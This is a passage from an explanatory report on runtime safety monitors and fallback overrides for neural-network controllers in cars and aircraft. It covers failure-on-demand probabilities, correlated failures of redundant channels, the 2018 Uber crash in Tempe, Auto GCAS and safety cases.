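Checking the network against a separate sensor works best when the danger depends on distance and speed. A radar cannot read a traffic light or a painted lane marking. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety monitors traditionally rely on redundant sources of observation, but that many vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to a neural network. Its example is finding the runway in a camera image during an aircraft's landing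 approach. A monitor for such a task has to judge the network by other means.

### Unfamiliar images and low confidence as warnings

Gerald Monroe proposed triggering the fallback when the network is likely to be wrong. The trigger could be an out-of-distribution detector, a program that measures how much an input differs from the training data and raises an alarm if it differs too much. The network's own confidence could also serve as the trigger.

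Neither unfamiliarity nor confidence measures the error itself. Dario and colleagues cite earlier work showing that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error, because a network may handle an unfamiliar image well and fail on a familiar one. They also note that networks are often overconfident when wrong. Confidence is least useful when a detector misses an object, because the detector normally attaches a score to each object it reports, so a missed pedestrian has no score to check.

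*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) measured how much such warnings help. The experiment used YOLOv8, a common object detector, to find people in 2,693 everyday photographs. Each warning method rejected the images it flagged as risky, with its threshold set to reject about 5 percent of the images in which the detector had found everyone. The researchers then counted how many of the people in the accepted images the detector had found.

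Without any warning method, the detector found 64.3 percent of people. Three standard out-of-distribution methods, which look for unfamiliar images, raised this only to between 65.1 and 65.5 percent. The researchers' own method raised it to 84.5 percent by predicting when the detector will miss someone. They trained it on examples of the detector's failures, and it compares the detector's internal signals with those of a larger, general-purpose vision network.

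That is a large improvement, but the detector still missed about one in six people in the images that the monitor accepted. On six kinds of unfamiliar image, with the same threshold, the new method averaged 34.2 percent and the three standard ones averaged 29.8 to 32.8 percent. Some of these images, such as cartoons and tattoos, have little to do with driving. On the most relevant kind, photographs taken in rain, snow or fog, the new method reached 71.4 percent and the standard ones about 68 percent.

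These figures are for single photographs, many of which show people who are small or partly hidden. A car approaching a pedestrian gets many chances to detect them, so its failure rate per encounter could be much lower. But the warning method is itself a trained network with an unknown error bound, so a monitor can use its warnings only as an extra reason to brake.

Engineers can also run two different perception networks and treat disagreement as a warning. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a system for automated cars that does this and has a second monitor that flags unfamiliar scenes. In initial tests, the first monitor detected inconsistencies between the networks and the second recognised new objects and unusual behaviour. The evaluation was qualitative and tested each monitor separately, so it gives no figure for how often both networks miss the same obstacle and therefore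 agree.

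## Failures shared by the network and its override

The braking car hits an obstacle only if the network and its override both fail, so the override prevents a collision only if it works when the network fails. Engineers call an occasion when a protective system has to act a *demand*, and the system's probability of failure on demand is the share of demands on which it fails. For the car, a demand is an obstacle it has to stop for. The network fails to brake in time for an unknown share p of these obstacles, and the override fails for a share q.

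### What q alone guarantees

Every collision requires a failure of the override, so collisions cannot be more frequent than the override's failures:

P(both fail) ≤ q

If the override's failure rate, q, is 1 in 10,000, the car hits at most one obstacle in 10,000, even if the network never brakes. This bound holds for any value of the network's failure rate, p, and however the two kinds of failure are related.

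It is tempting to claim more by multiplying. If the network fails for one obstacle in 1,000, then p × q is 1 in 10 million. But this is the collision rate only if the failures are independent, meaning that the override is no more likely to fail when the network has failed than at other times. The formula that always holds is

P(both fail) = p × P(override fails, given that the network has failed)

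With these numbers, the second factor could be as high as 0.1, meaning the override would fail one in ten times the car needs it. The collision rate would then be 1 in 10,000, a thousand times the product.

### How the network changes q

The bound holds only if q describes the demands that the car actually meets, and the network helps to determine those. An engineer might measure q by driving a test car towards obstacles on a straight road, and find one failure in 10,000 demands. The same override might fail once in ten demands when the car takes a bend too fast and the obstacle comes into view late. If the network's driving makes one demand in 100 of this second kind, then

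q = 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0011

which is eleven times the measured value. Retraining the network could raise q again without any change to the override. A failure rate measured with one network, or with a test driver, therefore does not meet the condition in Wan and colleagues' separation theorem that risk limits hold for every network.

Shared parts can matter even more. Suppose the network and the override use the same camera, which fails once in 1,000 demands and leaves both of them blind. Even if all their other failures are independent and as rare as before, the probability that both fail is

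0.001 + 0.999 × 0.001 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0010001

The camera now causes 9,999 of every 10,000 collisions, so making the rest of the override ten times as reliable would hardly help. The bound still holds, but the engineer who estimated q at 1 in 10,000 left out camera failures. With those included, q is about 11 in 10,000.

### A safer controller and a less effective monitor

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested whether training a network can make its monitor less effective. In the driving simulator CARLA, a single network trained by reinforcement learning did everything from perception to steering and braking. The monitor used a laser scanner and conventional software. It compared successive scans to estimate the distance and relative speed of objects ahead, and ordered emergency braking when the car came too close to one.

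The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in the same 2,400 driving scenarios, one for each combination of 150 trips, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The lightest traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

Each trip first ran without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. The researchers then repeated the recorded actions with the monitor switched on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Otherwise an early false alarm could have slowed the car and kept the dangerous situation from arising at all. They defined the monitor's *coverage* as the share of the network's crashes that it prevented. The results with twice as many vehicles were:

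| Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the network on its own became 26 percent safer, but the car with its monitor crashed 18 percent more often. In the lightest traffic, coverage fell from 76 to 57 percent. Averaged over all four traffic levels, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per km. An engineer who measured coverage at stage 2 and assumed it would stay the same would have predicted a rate of 0.107, 39 percent too low.

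Lower coverage does not by itself make a car less safe. If a network would cause 100 crashes and the monitor prevents 75, training that eliminates 40 of the preventable crashes reduces coverage to 58 percent, but 25 crashes remain, as before. The car becomes less safe only if the network causes more of the crashes that the monitor cannot prevent. Each version had at most 600 crashes per traffic level, so chance may account for part of the 18 percent. However, the car did worse at stage 5 than at stage 2 at all four levels.

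The monitor made every version of the car safer, and the car was safer at stage 5 than at stage 1. But the monitor could not cause crashes in the experiment, for example by braking needlessly in front of another car. Terrosi and colleagues also stopped training early. Without the monitor, even the best version crashed about every 3.4 km in the lightest traffic, so the crash rates are weak evidence about a mature product. The researchers present the results as proof that the effect can occur, and conclude that engineers have to reassess the whole car whenever they retrain the network.

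A monitor with a proven recoverable set spares them this work, but a monitor whose effectiveness they know only from tests does not.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers have long tried to prevent shared failures through design diversity, in which separate teams build the same thing in different ways. In N-version programming, for example, several teams write programs to one specification, and the computer runs them all and uses the majority answer.

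Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately to the same specification fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran a million random tests and compared the answers with those of a 28th program they had good reason to trust.

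The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right in 99 percent of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 tests. They did so in 1,255, and in two of those tests eight programs failed. One program from the University of California at Irvine failed only 936 tests in a million, but these included all 323 tests that a program from the University of Virginia failed, so it would have been useless as a backup for that program.

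The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when the computer rounds. Three points lie on a line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but other programmers tested for only one of these.

The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of inaccuracies. The study claimed only that engineers cannot calculate how much several versions improve reliability by assuming that the versions fail independently. Several versions may still be better than one. The question is topical again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out,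 language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program.

One explanation for shared failures is that some demands are harder than others for any program. Suppose 1 percent of demands are hard, and each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard demands and none of the easy ones. Each program then fails on one demand in 1,000. Even if their failures on hard demands are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, or one in 10,000. Multiplying their overall failure rates would give one in a million.

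### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which engineers may multiply probabilities after all. Their work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems for shutting down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software and was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

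Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if its design would never cause a critical failure, however long it is in use. Nobody can be certain that a channel is perfect, but an assessor can estimate the probability u that it is not. If p is the probability that the complicated channel fails on a demand, then

P(both fail) ≤ p × u

The argument is as follows:

- If the simple channel is perfect, the system does not fail.
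- If the simple channel is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever the complicated channel does. The system then fails with probability p.
- The simple channel either has a design fault or does not, and this is the same for every demand. Knowing it says nothing about whether the complicated channel will fail on the next demand, so multiplying p by u is valid.

If p is 1 in 1,000 and u is 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000. The great advantage of using u rather than q for an override is that u does not depend on which demands the network creates, because a perfect override works on all of them. Retraining the network may change p but does not change u.

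But the calculation requires an upper limit on p. If the assessor knows nothing about the network, the only safe value for p is 1, and the bound becomes u, or 1 in 100. The bound also averages over two possibilities. A system with a perfect simple channel never fails, while one with an imperfect channel may fail on one demand in 1,000, and the assessor does not know which one the engineers have built.

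The two estimates can also influence each other. An assessor who sees the complicated channel fail in testing may suspect that the designers misunderstood the requirements, which would affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that some shared fault defeats the whole system:

P(system fails) ≤ C + p × u

If C is 1 in 100,000, the bound in the example doubles to 2 in 100,000. Improving both channels until p and u are each 1 in 10,000 reduces their product to 1 in 100 million, but the total stays just above 1 in 100,000. British nuclear guidance recommends against claiming a probability below 1 in 100,000 for shared faults. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the method to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, but the assessor's beliefs about the two channels may still depend on each other.

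Littlewood and Rushby give an example of a shared fault. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one that appeared healthier was in charge, but a fault prevented its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The monitor had the right information, but the rule for using it relied on the same mistaken criterion for a healthy computer.

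### Separate networks and separate sensors

No large perception network can credibly be called perfect, so engineers who pair two of them have to account for how their errors are related. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured the correlation between the errors of small networks that recognised handwritten letters or objects in tiny photographs. This correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both networks always fail together. Even when the two networks had different training images, architectures and starting weights, it was 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. Each letter network was wrong on about 10 percent of images. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 1 percent of images, but a correlation of 0.58 raises this to about 6.5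 percent.

For two networks with the same small failure probability p and correlation ρ, the researchers give the approximation

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

If two networks each fail on one demand in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail together on one demand in 100 million. A correlation of only 0.01 raises this to one in a million. Training the networks to make different mistakes lowered the correlation but also made each network less accurate. Showing them three-dimensional digits from different directions, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but still not enough. These were easy tasks with frequent errors, and the rare failures of a system used on the road may be more strongly correlated or less so.

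Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, goes further by using physically different sensors. One channel has only cameras, and the other has only radar and lidar (laser scanners). According to Mobileye, the probability that both channels miss a critical object is the product of their individual probabilities of missing it. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) calculates that if each channel fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, the two fail together once in 100 million hours. In *Autonomous decisions* (2024), Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz give the company's target as one failure in 10 million hours.

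This method is appealing because it needs far less testing. By the 3/n rule, each channel needs 30,000 hours without a failure, whereas testing the complete system against the target would take 30 million. But without any assumption about how the failures are related, these tests only support an upper limit of one joint failure per 10,000 hours. To meet the target, the radar and lidar channel must fail in no more than one in 1,000 cases where the camera channel fails.

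A camera network and an override that uses radar or lidar should share fewer failures than two camera networks would. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, assume only approximate independence and argue that the sensors make mistakes for different reasons. Low sun, for example, can blind a camera while a radar goes on measuring distances. Radar and lidar are best counted as one channel, because *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) warns that they may both miss the same stationary object when the software struggles to separate it from the background, as it sometimes does.

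Other faults can affect every sensor. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that can freeze or delay the data before the system combines it, and calibration faults that can shift the measured positions of objects while each sensor still appears healthy.

According to *AV safety demands true redundancy*, Mobileye develops its channels in two separate fleets, one with only cameras and one with only radar and lidar. This is a good test of whether each channel can drive without the other. But the two fleets never encounter the same obstacle at the same moment, so the test cannot measure how often both channels would miss it.

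Cars that carry both channels could record how often the two fail together, but this would take as long as testing the complete system. To show that the second channel shares fewer than one in 1,000 of the camera channel's failures, engineers would need about 3,000 camera failures, none of them shared. At one camera failure per 10,000 hours, collecting them would take 30 million hours. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that, in general, proving that a correlation is low enough takes about as much data as redundancy was supposed to save.

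### A guard that needs a network

Some overrides don't need a neural network. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain volume of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check that the aircraft is inside that volume and a conventional guidance system can keep it there, so an assessor can reasonably consider the override possibly perfect.

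A car in traffic is harder to guard, because the guard has to know where the other road users are. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby note that perception is difficult without AI, "so the guard itself may use AI". Engineers then cannot analyse the guard thoroughly enough to claim that it might be perfect, so they have to rely on a measured q. Bloomfield and Rushby call for AI-based checkers that are "diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". Diversity makes shared failures less likely, but engineers still have to demonstrate the guard's greater reliability on the demands that the network creates, and repeat the demonstration when they retrain either network.

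A compromise is to limit the guard to a task that conventional software can perform, such as emergency braking for obstacles ahead. Such a guard may be very reliable, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that forward collisions are only one of many hazards. They cite an American study that sorted human drivers' crashes into 37 categories. For any hazard that the guard cannot detect, q is 1 and the car's safety depends on the network alone.

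## Whether a safe fallback exists and what it costs

The argument for overriding a network depends on having a simpler controller that can keep the system safe on its own. This is a reasonable assumption for the braking car, because every car has brakes. Other machines cannot simply stop, and for some tasks nobody has a simpler controller that works at all. Even with a good fallback, each time the monitor switches to it unnecessarily, the system stops doing its job, and the intervention may itself be dangerous.

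### What different machines can fall back on

According to Nesti and colleagues, a fallback typically halts the system or controls it with classical techniques. A halt suits a factory robot arm. An arm moving at 1 m/s that can slow by 5 m/s every second stops within 10 cm, and if its brakes hold the joints in place, it can stay there indefinitely. The main downside is lost production. However, an arm that has pinned someone against a wall should back away instead of stopping, so the designer still has to consider what the arm was doing.

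A car can also stop, but the driver behind may run into it. Suppose both cars are going 20 m/s, 20 m apart, and the one in front slows by 5 m/s every second. If the driver behind takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide with a speed difference of 7.5 m/s. The proof that the car never hits a stationary obstacle is still correct, because the safe set used in the proof does not account for traffic behind.

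An aircraft has to keep flying, and it can circle in clear air only until its fuel runs out, so a complete fallback must also be able to land. Some light aircraft have an emergency system that lands them automatically, and others carry a parachute for the whole aircraft. The right manoeuvre also depends on the type of aircraft. A fighter can escape a mountain by pulling up, but a heavily loaded transport may have to turn away.

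A walking robot may have no safe fallback. If it freezes in mid-stride, it falls over, and engineers may have no hand-designed controller to take over. If the only safe fallback is to stand still on all its feet, the recoverable set contains only states from which the robot can reach that position, and the monitor might block every normal step. The designer could instead make falling harmless, for example with a harness or a padded floor. The safe set would then include falls, but the robot could work only where the harness or padding was available.

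### Safe but not working

If a fallback did the job as well as the network, the network would be unnecessary. The fallback for Nesti and colleagues' pendulum nearly matches the network, because it can balance the pole by itself. But their rover's fallback can only slow or stop the rover, and the artificial pancreas's fallback can only withhold insulin, even when the patient needs it.

The safety guarantee also doesn't limit how often the fallback acts, so a monitor that never let the car move would satisfy it. If a monitor stops a car after every 100 s of driving on average, and the car takes 30 s to get going again, the car spends 23 percent of its time in fallback.

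### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one command in a million is dangerous, and the monitor stops every dangerous command but also stops one safe command in 1,000. In a million commands, it makes one justified intervention and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 0.1 percent of its interventions are justified. For half of them to be justified, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in a million.

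At ten commands a second, this monitor raises a false alarm every 100 seconds and a true one every 28 hours. In practice, the same mistake may affect many successive commands, so the interventions would be fewer and longer. The monitor makes the car safer only if its interventions prevent more crashes than they cause. If each dangerous command would have led to a crash, the monitor prevents one crash per million commands but also raises 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in 1,000 of those false alarms must cause a crash for the car to be safer overall.

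The designer can reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but it then misses more dangers. For example, suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and its distance sensor has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 m. The obstacle is usually 73 m away, but at one check in a million it is 53 m away and the fallback has to act. If the monitor decides from a single reading, the results are:

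| Monitor intervenes below a reading of | Dangers missed | False alarms per million checks |
|---|---|---|
| 63 m | 2.3% | 22,750 |
| 58 m | 16% | 1,350 |
| 53 m | 50% | 32 |

With the current sensor, no threshold keeps both missed dangers and false alarms rare. Halving the sensor's noise would help much more than changing the threshold. With half the noise and a threshold of 63 m, the monitor would miss 0.003 percent of dangers and raise 32 false alarms per million checks.

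### What a safety margin takes away

A margin for sensor error or wet roads makes the fallback take over earlier, which leaves the network a smaller operating region. With checks every 0.1 s and no margin, the network may drive the car at up to 21.5 m/s at 60 m from the obstacle. A 10 m margin reduces this to 19.4 m/s, and a 30 m margin to 14.4 m/s. If the sensor is accurate and the road is dry, every command the monitor blocks only because of the margin is a false alarm.

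The same percentage margin removes a larger share of a region's volume when the system has more state variables. Trimming a region by 10 percent in every direction removes about a third of its volume with four variables and 72 percent with twelve. Nesti and colleagues' pendulum has four. Its fallback took over at the edge of an ellipsoid and returned control inside a smaller one, which was about 32 percent as wide in each direction and had only 1 percent of the volume.

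### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had two automatic systems capable of emergency braking, but one was switched off and the other withheld it.

Volvo had built the car with a system that brakes for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. The car deactivated it whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for prioritizing braking commands if both systems sent them.

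Uber's own software could brake, but in an emergency it first waited for one second. An emergency was any situation where avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s², or one that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. During the wait, called "action suppression", the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The human operator could also take over, but the software didn't alert them when the wait began. If full braking could still prevent the collision after the wait, the software braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually.

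The radar detected the woman 5.6 s before the impact. The software had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not detect that she was crossing the road. It detected the emergency 1.2 s before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 19 m/s, and then delayed its response by one second. By then, braking within its limits could not prevent the collision, so it sounded the alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 s before it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (17 m/s).

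Uber told the investigators that it added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The NTSB does not list this concern among the reasons for switching off Volvo's system, although misread radar signals could have caused false alarms there too. In both cases, Uber relied on the operator to act instead. The operator had been looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads.

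Besides the delay, the car's limit on how quickly braking could build up was also a problem. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 22 m from the woman when the software recognised the emergency. Even if it had started braking at once, it would still have hit her at about 15.5 m/s under that limit. The higher limit that Uber adopted later would have reduced the impact speed to about 10.5 m/s, though recognising her sooner would have helped more.

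Volvo simulated what its own system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system began braking 1.4 s before the original time of impact and avoided the collision in 17 variations, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the impact speed was below 10 mph (4.5 m/s). These results suggest that a fallback already installed in the car might have saved her, although the simulation probably overstates the system's performance because it assumed ideal sensors and a constant walking speed.

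The incompatibility was also fixable. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, before Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it had changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority. Volvo's emergency braking then stayed on during tests, and Uber removed the one-second delay. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph (11 m/s), initially on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about faster or busier roads.

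Besides false alarms, the risk of being hit from behind was a reason for caution about sudden braking. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many followed unnecessary braking.

### An override that pilots leave on

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rescued the unconscious student pilot over Arizona. It uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on a stored terrain map and continually predicts the path of an emergency pull-up. If that path is about to touch the terrain, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot.

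Earlier systems on the F-16 only warned the pilot. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that there had been six such systems and that the accident rate had not changed. Warnings could not save an unconscious pilot, and they often came so early that pilots ignored them or switched the systems off.

The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the designers decided when the system should act. Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions, pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit and rated their anxiety. These tests showed how late a recovery had to start for a pilot not to consider it a nuisance. The "nuisance budget" is the time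 between that point and the last moment at which the aircraft can still clear the ground.

Burns said that pilots did not want to get within about 1.5 s of impact, so the team set the system to act with 0.25 to 0.8 s of reaction time left. A pilot who is in control has normally pulled up by then. Pilots can switch the system off, so their trust in it matters. The 15 test pilots Lyons and colleagues interviewed trusted it mainly because it could avoid false alarms.

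The braking car has a similar window when it approaches a stationary obstacle in its lane. A driver who slows by a comfortable 2.5 m/s every second has to start braking 90 m away, and the fallback takes over at 52.9 m. At 20 m/s, the car covers the distance between these points in 1.9 s, and if it has not started braking by then, something is probably wrong. But a driver who intends to steer round a parked lorry may pass the 52.9 m point without braking, and a pedestrian at the kerb may or may not step out. Normal driving and the start of an accident can then look the same until it is too late to stop.

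Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in 12 incidents since late 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel's F-16s will get the system. It also reports a speech in which the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division still gave these figures, as a minimum. The US Navy also plans to install the system, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

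The number of lives saved does not give the system's success rate. Even if the system had never failed, 12 successes in a row would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that it fails in fewer than about 22 percent of the cases where it is needed. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98 percent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, but Lyons and colleagues present that figure as a design aim, based on past accidents.

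Avoiding the ground also suits an override unusually well, because the ground does not move, the map is available before take-off, and a fighter can pull up hard. Other aircraft make the task harder, since pulling up to avoid the ground could cause a mid-air collision. A companion system for avoiding other aircraft therefore chooses among nine manoeuvres. Engineers combining the two systems had to decide which commands take priority, and the Volvo's brake module had no such rule.

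### Making interventions cheaper

One way to handle false alarms is to make each one less harmful. A safety filter that changes a command only slightly might slow the car at 2.2 m/s², whereas a switch to the fallback would brake at 5 m/s². The driver 20 m behind, still taking 1.5 s to react and then braking at 5 m/s², would come less than 5 m closer with the filter but would hit the car after a switch to the fallback. The filter has to start braking earlier to achieve this, and it cannot brake gently if a false obstacle appears 50 m ahead.

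Returning control to the network quickly also reduces the time spent in fallback. If the car in the earlier example needed 3 s instead of 30 to recover from each false alarm, it would spend 3 percent of its time in fallback instead of 23. In Phan and colleagues' experiments with the balanced pole and the artificial pancreas, the program simulated the network's next commands and returned control only if none of them would trigger the fallback again soon. A good rule for returning control also allows a simpler fallback, because the fallback only has to keep the system safe until the network can take over again.

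The simulation helps only if it matches reality. An error in the simulation is likely to cause rapid switching between the two controllers, but it does not make the system unsafe, because the monitor still checks every command.

### Training with the override

A network that learned to avoid triggering the override would cause fewer interventions of both kinds. Training with the override active seems a natural way to teach this, but it can have the opposite effect, as it did for Phan and colleagues' pole-balancing networks that learned from the fallback's commands. To check whether the fallback's particular style was to blame, the researchers repeated the training with randomly chosen safe commands as replacements. They then tested each network from 1,000 starting positions without the override:

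| Training method | Runs with an unrecoverable command | Average steps completed, by algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the fallback's commands | 1,000 of 1,000 | 15 and 15 |
| Learned from random safe commands | 1,000 of 1,000 | 2 and 14 |
| Penalised for its own unrecoverable commands | 0 of 1,000 | 500 and 500 (the maximum) |

Random replacements did not help, so the fallback's style was not to blame.

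*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) tested the effect more widely, with 880 networks in 88 configurations. Networks trained with an override sometimes became dependent on it. Penalising interventions was among the most effective methods, and reward design generally mattered more than keeping the network safe during training. The researchers had not yet tested whether these results carry over to real robots or noisy sensors.

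Dependence on the override can also leave the network with little control over the system. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained networks to choose both a command and the time until the next one. When the researchers fixed the time for a pendulum and let the network learn only the command, the override acted on 80.6 percent of steps, and the system behaved like a conventional linear controller. When the networks also chose the time, training with the override in place was useful because they learned to wait longer between commands than they could have learned to from the reward alone.

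A network that depends on the override does not invalidate the safety proof. But if the override's reliability is known only from tests, this dependence removes a layer of protection. The override is rarely needed when the network fails on one demand in 1,000, but if the network fails on nearly every demand, the system's failure rate is almost equal to the override's.

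## Trusting the system without trusting the network

An engineer who adds an override to a neural network still has to convince someone, usually a regulator, that the whole system is safe. Some specialists would base that argument almost entirely on the override. Others think the argument also needs evidence about the network itself, partly because an override can't check everything.

### Safe use of AI or safe AI

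Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers should aim for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". Under this approach, engineers treat the network as an untrusted black box and use other components to check or guard it from outside. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it intrinsically difficult to make the AI itself trustworthy, and say that attempts to do so typically provide little credible assurance.

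Their reason is that testing alone is not enough for a critical system. Engineers also have to know how it works, how it fails and why it has the properties they need. They can know this about conventional software, including a guard written in it, but not about a large network. Further training removes some faults, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that language models have huge numbers of individually rare defects. The same may be true of a driving network. Suppose it has 10,000 separate faults, and each causes a dangerous command once in 100 million km. Together they cause one every 10,000 km. Finding and correcting 100 of them would take a lot of work and reduce the rate by only 1 percent.

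Aviation regulators already judge components by their place in a system. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. If engineers can provide only weak assurance for one component, the design must generally include another that compensates for it.

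The National Academies focus more on the network itself. They conclude that current machine-learning components do not meet safety-critical standards, and that developers must redesign them to maintain verified accuracy in all the conditions the system is designed for.

Their best argument is that guards often depend on learned components too. Suppose a car may drive itself only on motorways, in daylight and in good weather. It needs a detector that recognises when those conditions end. Satellite navigation can show that the car is on a motorway, but detecting fog may require a camera and a neural network. If the detector misses the fog, the car keeps driving in conditions for which nobody has checked its sensors.

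Detectors of unfamiliar objects have a similar weakness. A network learns to represent only the features its training task required, so the detector may fail to flag an object that is new in some other respect. Engineers can test the detector on new objects they have thought of, but the error rate they measure is valid only if those objects resemble the ones the car will meet. The National Academies note that nobody can check this before deployment.

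The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has a different objection. It considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. It wants people to be able to examine how an AI system works after a failure and when they want to improve it. A guard may prevent an accident, but it doesn't show why the network keeps giving the command that the guard has to block.

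The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. The National Academies would have designers set each network's accuracy target by weighing the cost of more data against the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the design, so a good guard can justify a less accurate network. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard for perception may need AI itself. In practice, the two sides differ over how many hazards a guard without a network can cover. A radar can guard against hitting a stationary obstacle, but a guard against running a red light needs a vision network too, so guarding the black box still requires knowing how reliable such a network is.

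The National Academies describe how evidence about a network could be gathered. Designers divide the operating domain into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and set an accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where errors do more harm. A separate team then collects its own test data and measures the error rate in every scenario. The team also checks whether the network relies on shortcuts. For example, one network meant to distinguish bears from dogs relied on snow in the background, a fault that testers can expose by changing the background and keeping the animal the same. This is much better evidence than one overall accuracy figure, but it still consists of error rates, which are all subject to the limits of testing.

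### A safety case for the braking car

Engineers set out such evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. It starts from one top claim and breaks it down into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. British nuclear plants and military aircraft have safety cases, and UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is built around them. A *defeater* is a fact that would make a claim false despite its evidence, and reviewers of a safety case spend much of their effort looking for defeaters.

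For the car with an override, the top claim could be that it will not hit a stationary obstacle in its lane on the roads where it may drive, whatever the network outputs. It needs at least five supporting claims:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking slows the car by at least 5 m/s every second, after at most half a second | Brake tests with worn tyres and a full load | Ice, or a wet road outside the tested range |
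| The monitor's distance reading is never too long by more than its margin | Radar specification and tests on many kinds of obstacle | An obstacle that the radar software discards as background |
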